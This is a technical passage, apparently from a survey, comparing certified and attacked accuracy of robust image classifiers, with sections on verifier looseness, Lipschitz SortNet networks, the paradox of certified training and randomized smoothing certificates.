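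Subtracting AD-CERT's certified accuracy from the highest attacked accuracy at each radius gives the gap between networks, in percentage points.

| | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attacked accuracy | 73.62 | 73.71 |
| Highest certified accuracy of a ReLU network | 65.08 | 35.84 |
| Gap between the networks | 8.54 | 37.87 |
| Part due to different attacked accuracies | 5.23 | 37.02 |
| Part within the AD-CERT network | 3.31 | 0.85 |

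At 8/255, the record attacked and certified accuracies are 38 points apart. The gap between the AD-CERT network's own attacked and certified accuracies is about 2% of that, so a perfect verifier would narrow the 38-point gap by at most one point. At 2/255, a perfect verifier could narrow the gap between the records by up to 39%.

The gap at 2/255 would probably be larger if the comparison included the large networks on RobustBench. Any image that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255, so the record network's attacked accuracy at 2/255 should lie between about 73.71% and its clean accuracy of 93.68%. The gap to AD-CERT would then be between 9 and 29 points, instead of 8.54.

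Most of the 37-point difference in attacked accuracy at 8/255 comes from clean accuracy, where the two networks are 40 points apart. Attacks lower the record network's accuracy by 19.97 points and the AD-CERT network's by 17.00. But the AD-CERT network loses a larger share of the images it classifies correctly without an attack, 32% compared with 21%.

Making a network easy to certify accounts for only part of this difference. The record network is also much larger than the AD-CERT network and learned from far more images. The highest attacked accuracy at 8/255 among seven-layer networks is 42.48%, from an adversarially trained network, and is only 5.79 points above AD-CERT's. The record network's is another 31.23 points higher, and neither it nor the adversarially trained seven-layer network had certified training.

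The gap between networks is small on MNIST. At radius 0.3, the EDAC network has an attacked accuracy of 95.02%, and AD-CERT has a certified accuracy of 93.98%. At radius 0.1, the corresponding gap is less than half a percentage point.

A different kind of network, SortNet, holds the overall certified record at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) introduced it. Each neuron sorts its inputs and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. If no pixel changes by more than epsilon, no class score can change by more than epsilon, so a prediction is certified when its score leads every other class's by more than 2 · epsilon. Checking this takes one run of the network. SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023)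 raised this to 41.78% by adding generated training images.

The certified record is 31.93 points below the attacked record. SortNet's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy of about 55%, so lost clean accuracy accounts for at least 19 of those points. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, well below that of the best ReLU networks.

### What a perfect verifier would change

A perfect verifier would barely change the certified accuracy of the certified-trained networks at 8/255, but it could greatly raise that of adversarially trained ones. De Palma ran branch-and-bound on the adversarially trained teachers used for CC-Dist. At 2/255, the teacher's attacked accuracy was 73.26%, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, compared with 64.4% of the same images for the student. At 8/255, the teacher's attacked accuracy was 41.62%, and the verifier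 certified none of the 500.

The gap between attacked and certified accuracy for each teacher network is therefore about as large as its attacked accuracy, and nobody knows how much of that gap comes from a loose verifier. If the 2/255 teacher's true robust accuracy were at least 66%, a perfect verifier would give it the certified record, with higher clean accuracy than any certified-trained network.

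Mao and colleagues also list certified accuracies of about zero for adversarially trained networks, but their evidence is weaker because they tried only ten images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time.

Verifier looseness also affects which networks researchers choose to train. A network trained with a small α has higher clean accuracy but needs a stronger verifier to certify it. De Palma and colleagues found that CC-IBP best balanced clean and certified accuracy with an α of about 0.01 at radius 2/255 and about 0.5 at 8/255. They note that a larger α seems to help against larger perturbations, for which branch-and-bound is less effective. Part of the clean accuracy lost at 8/255 may therefore result indirectly from loose verification.

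De Palma's experiments with CC-Dist show this effect more directly. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, clean and attacked accuracy rose steadily as the weight on matching the teacher increased, while certified accuracy rose and then fell. Certified accuracy peaked at a lower weight when measured with fast incomplete verifiers than with branch-and-bound. Researchers with only the fast verifiers would thus have chosen a network with lower clean accuracy.

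This indirect effect is limited for the seven-layer architecture at 8/255. No training method in these comparisons gives that architecture an attacked accuracy above 42.48%, so its true robust accuracy cannot be higher than that. Unless training also improves, better verifiers could add at most 6.64 points to AD-CERT's certified accuracy, even counting the networks they would make worth training. Closing the rest of the gap would require certificates for much larger networks.

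### Whether tighter bounds train better networks

Even if loose bounds limit which networks researchers can find, interval training often does better than training with tighter bounds. As noted earlier, tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues called this the paradox of certified training, in a 2022 paper of that name. According to Melis and colleagues and Mao and colleagues, Jovanović's team traced the difficulty to tighter bounds that jump suddenly or depend on the weights in complicated ways.

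CROWN's rule for choosing a lower line can produce such a jump. If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1.01, the rule gives y ≥ z, which allows an output as low as −1. If a tiny change in the weights moves the range to between −1.01 and 1, the rule gives y ≥ 0, and the lowest allowed output jumps to 0. Training follows the slope of the loss, which does not reflect the jump. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

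Mao and colleagues' results suggest that the paradox depends on the radius. They tuned and compared interval training and CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter linear bound for the output.

| Data and radius | Intervals, certified | CROWN-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 57.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 32.59% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 22.14% |

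The tighter bound gave better networks at the two small radii and a worse one at 8/255. MTL-IBP did better than both bounds at the small radii, although its loss isn't a bound on the worst-case loss.

De Palma and colleagues tested whether a training loss works better when it is closer to the worst-case loss. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several values of α and estimated the worst-case loss on 100 held-out images by running branch-and-bound for 15 seconds per rival class. The training loss closest to the worst-case loss didn't always produce the best balance between clean and worst-case loss. At 2/255, the best networks came from training losses above the worst-case loss, and at 8/255 from training losses below it.

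The best networks at small radii also have very loose interval bounds. Mao and colleagues found that, at the smaller radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with looser interval bounds had higher certified accuracy. Such networks can be certified only because branch-and-bound gives much tighter bounds than the intervals used in training.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates without analysing the network's neurons. It runs any base classifier on many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the class predicted most often. The certificate applies to this noise-averaged classifier, not to the base classifier.

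Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let pA and pB be the vote shares of the top two classes. Brau and colleagues give the certified l2 radius as

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. For any base classifier, moving the image a distance d changes Φ⁻¹ of a vote share by at most d/σ. With σ = 0.25 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 0.32.

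Certified accuracies from smoothing don't belong in the tables above, because those use the l-infinity norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an l2 distance of 1.74. Certifying that distance with σ = 0.25 would require that fewer than two in a trillion noisy copies vote for another class. More noise increases the certified radius for the same vote shares, but also makes the images harder to classify.

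Even with exact vote shares, the certificate can be loose because it must hold for every base classifier that has those shares. It is exact, for example, when the base classifier returns class A on one side of a flat boundary and class B on the other. If A gets 90% of the votes, the certified radius is 1.28σ, which is also the distance from the image to the boundary, where the smoothed prediction changes.

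Now suppose the classifier returns B only inside a flat band of width σ. Noise lands in the band at most about 38% of the time, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere. At an image where A gets 90% of the votes, the certified radius is still 1.28σ, although the true radius is infinite.

Sampling loosens the certificate further. Nobody can calculate a large network's vote shares exactly, so the method estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies, and the certificate holds only with a chosen probability. If the network classifies all of 100,000 copies as A, then A's true share is above 99.993% with 99.9% confidence. That gives a radius of about 3.8σ, the largest that any image can get from that many copies, however robust it is.

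A fair attack has to target the smoothed classifier, with the same noise level and l2 radius as the certificate. It should average gradients over many noisy copies of the image and count as successful only if a large fresh sample of votes shows that the winning class has changed. An image does not contradict the certificate just because the base classifier misclassifies it or one noisy copy of it.

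With such an attack, the gap between attacked and certified accuracy still comes from looseness in the certificate and vulnerabilities the attack misses, apart from the small chance of a false certificate. Using more noisy copies reduces part of the looseness, but removing the rest would require a certificate that uses more information about the base classifier than its vote shares.
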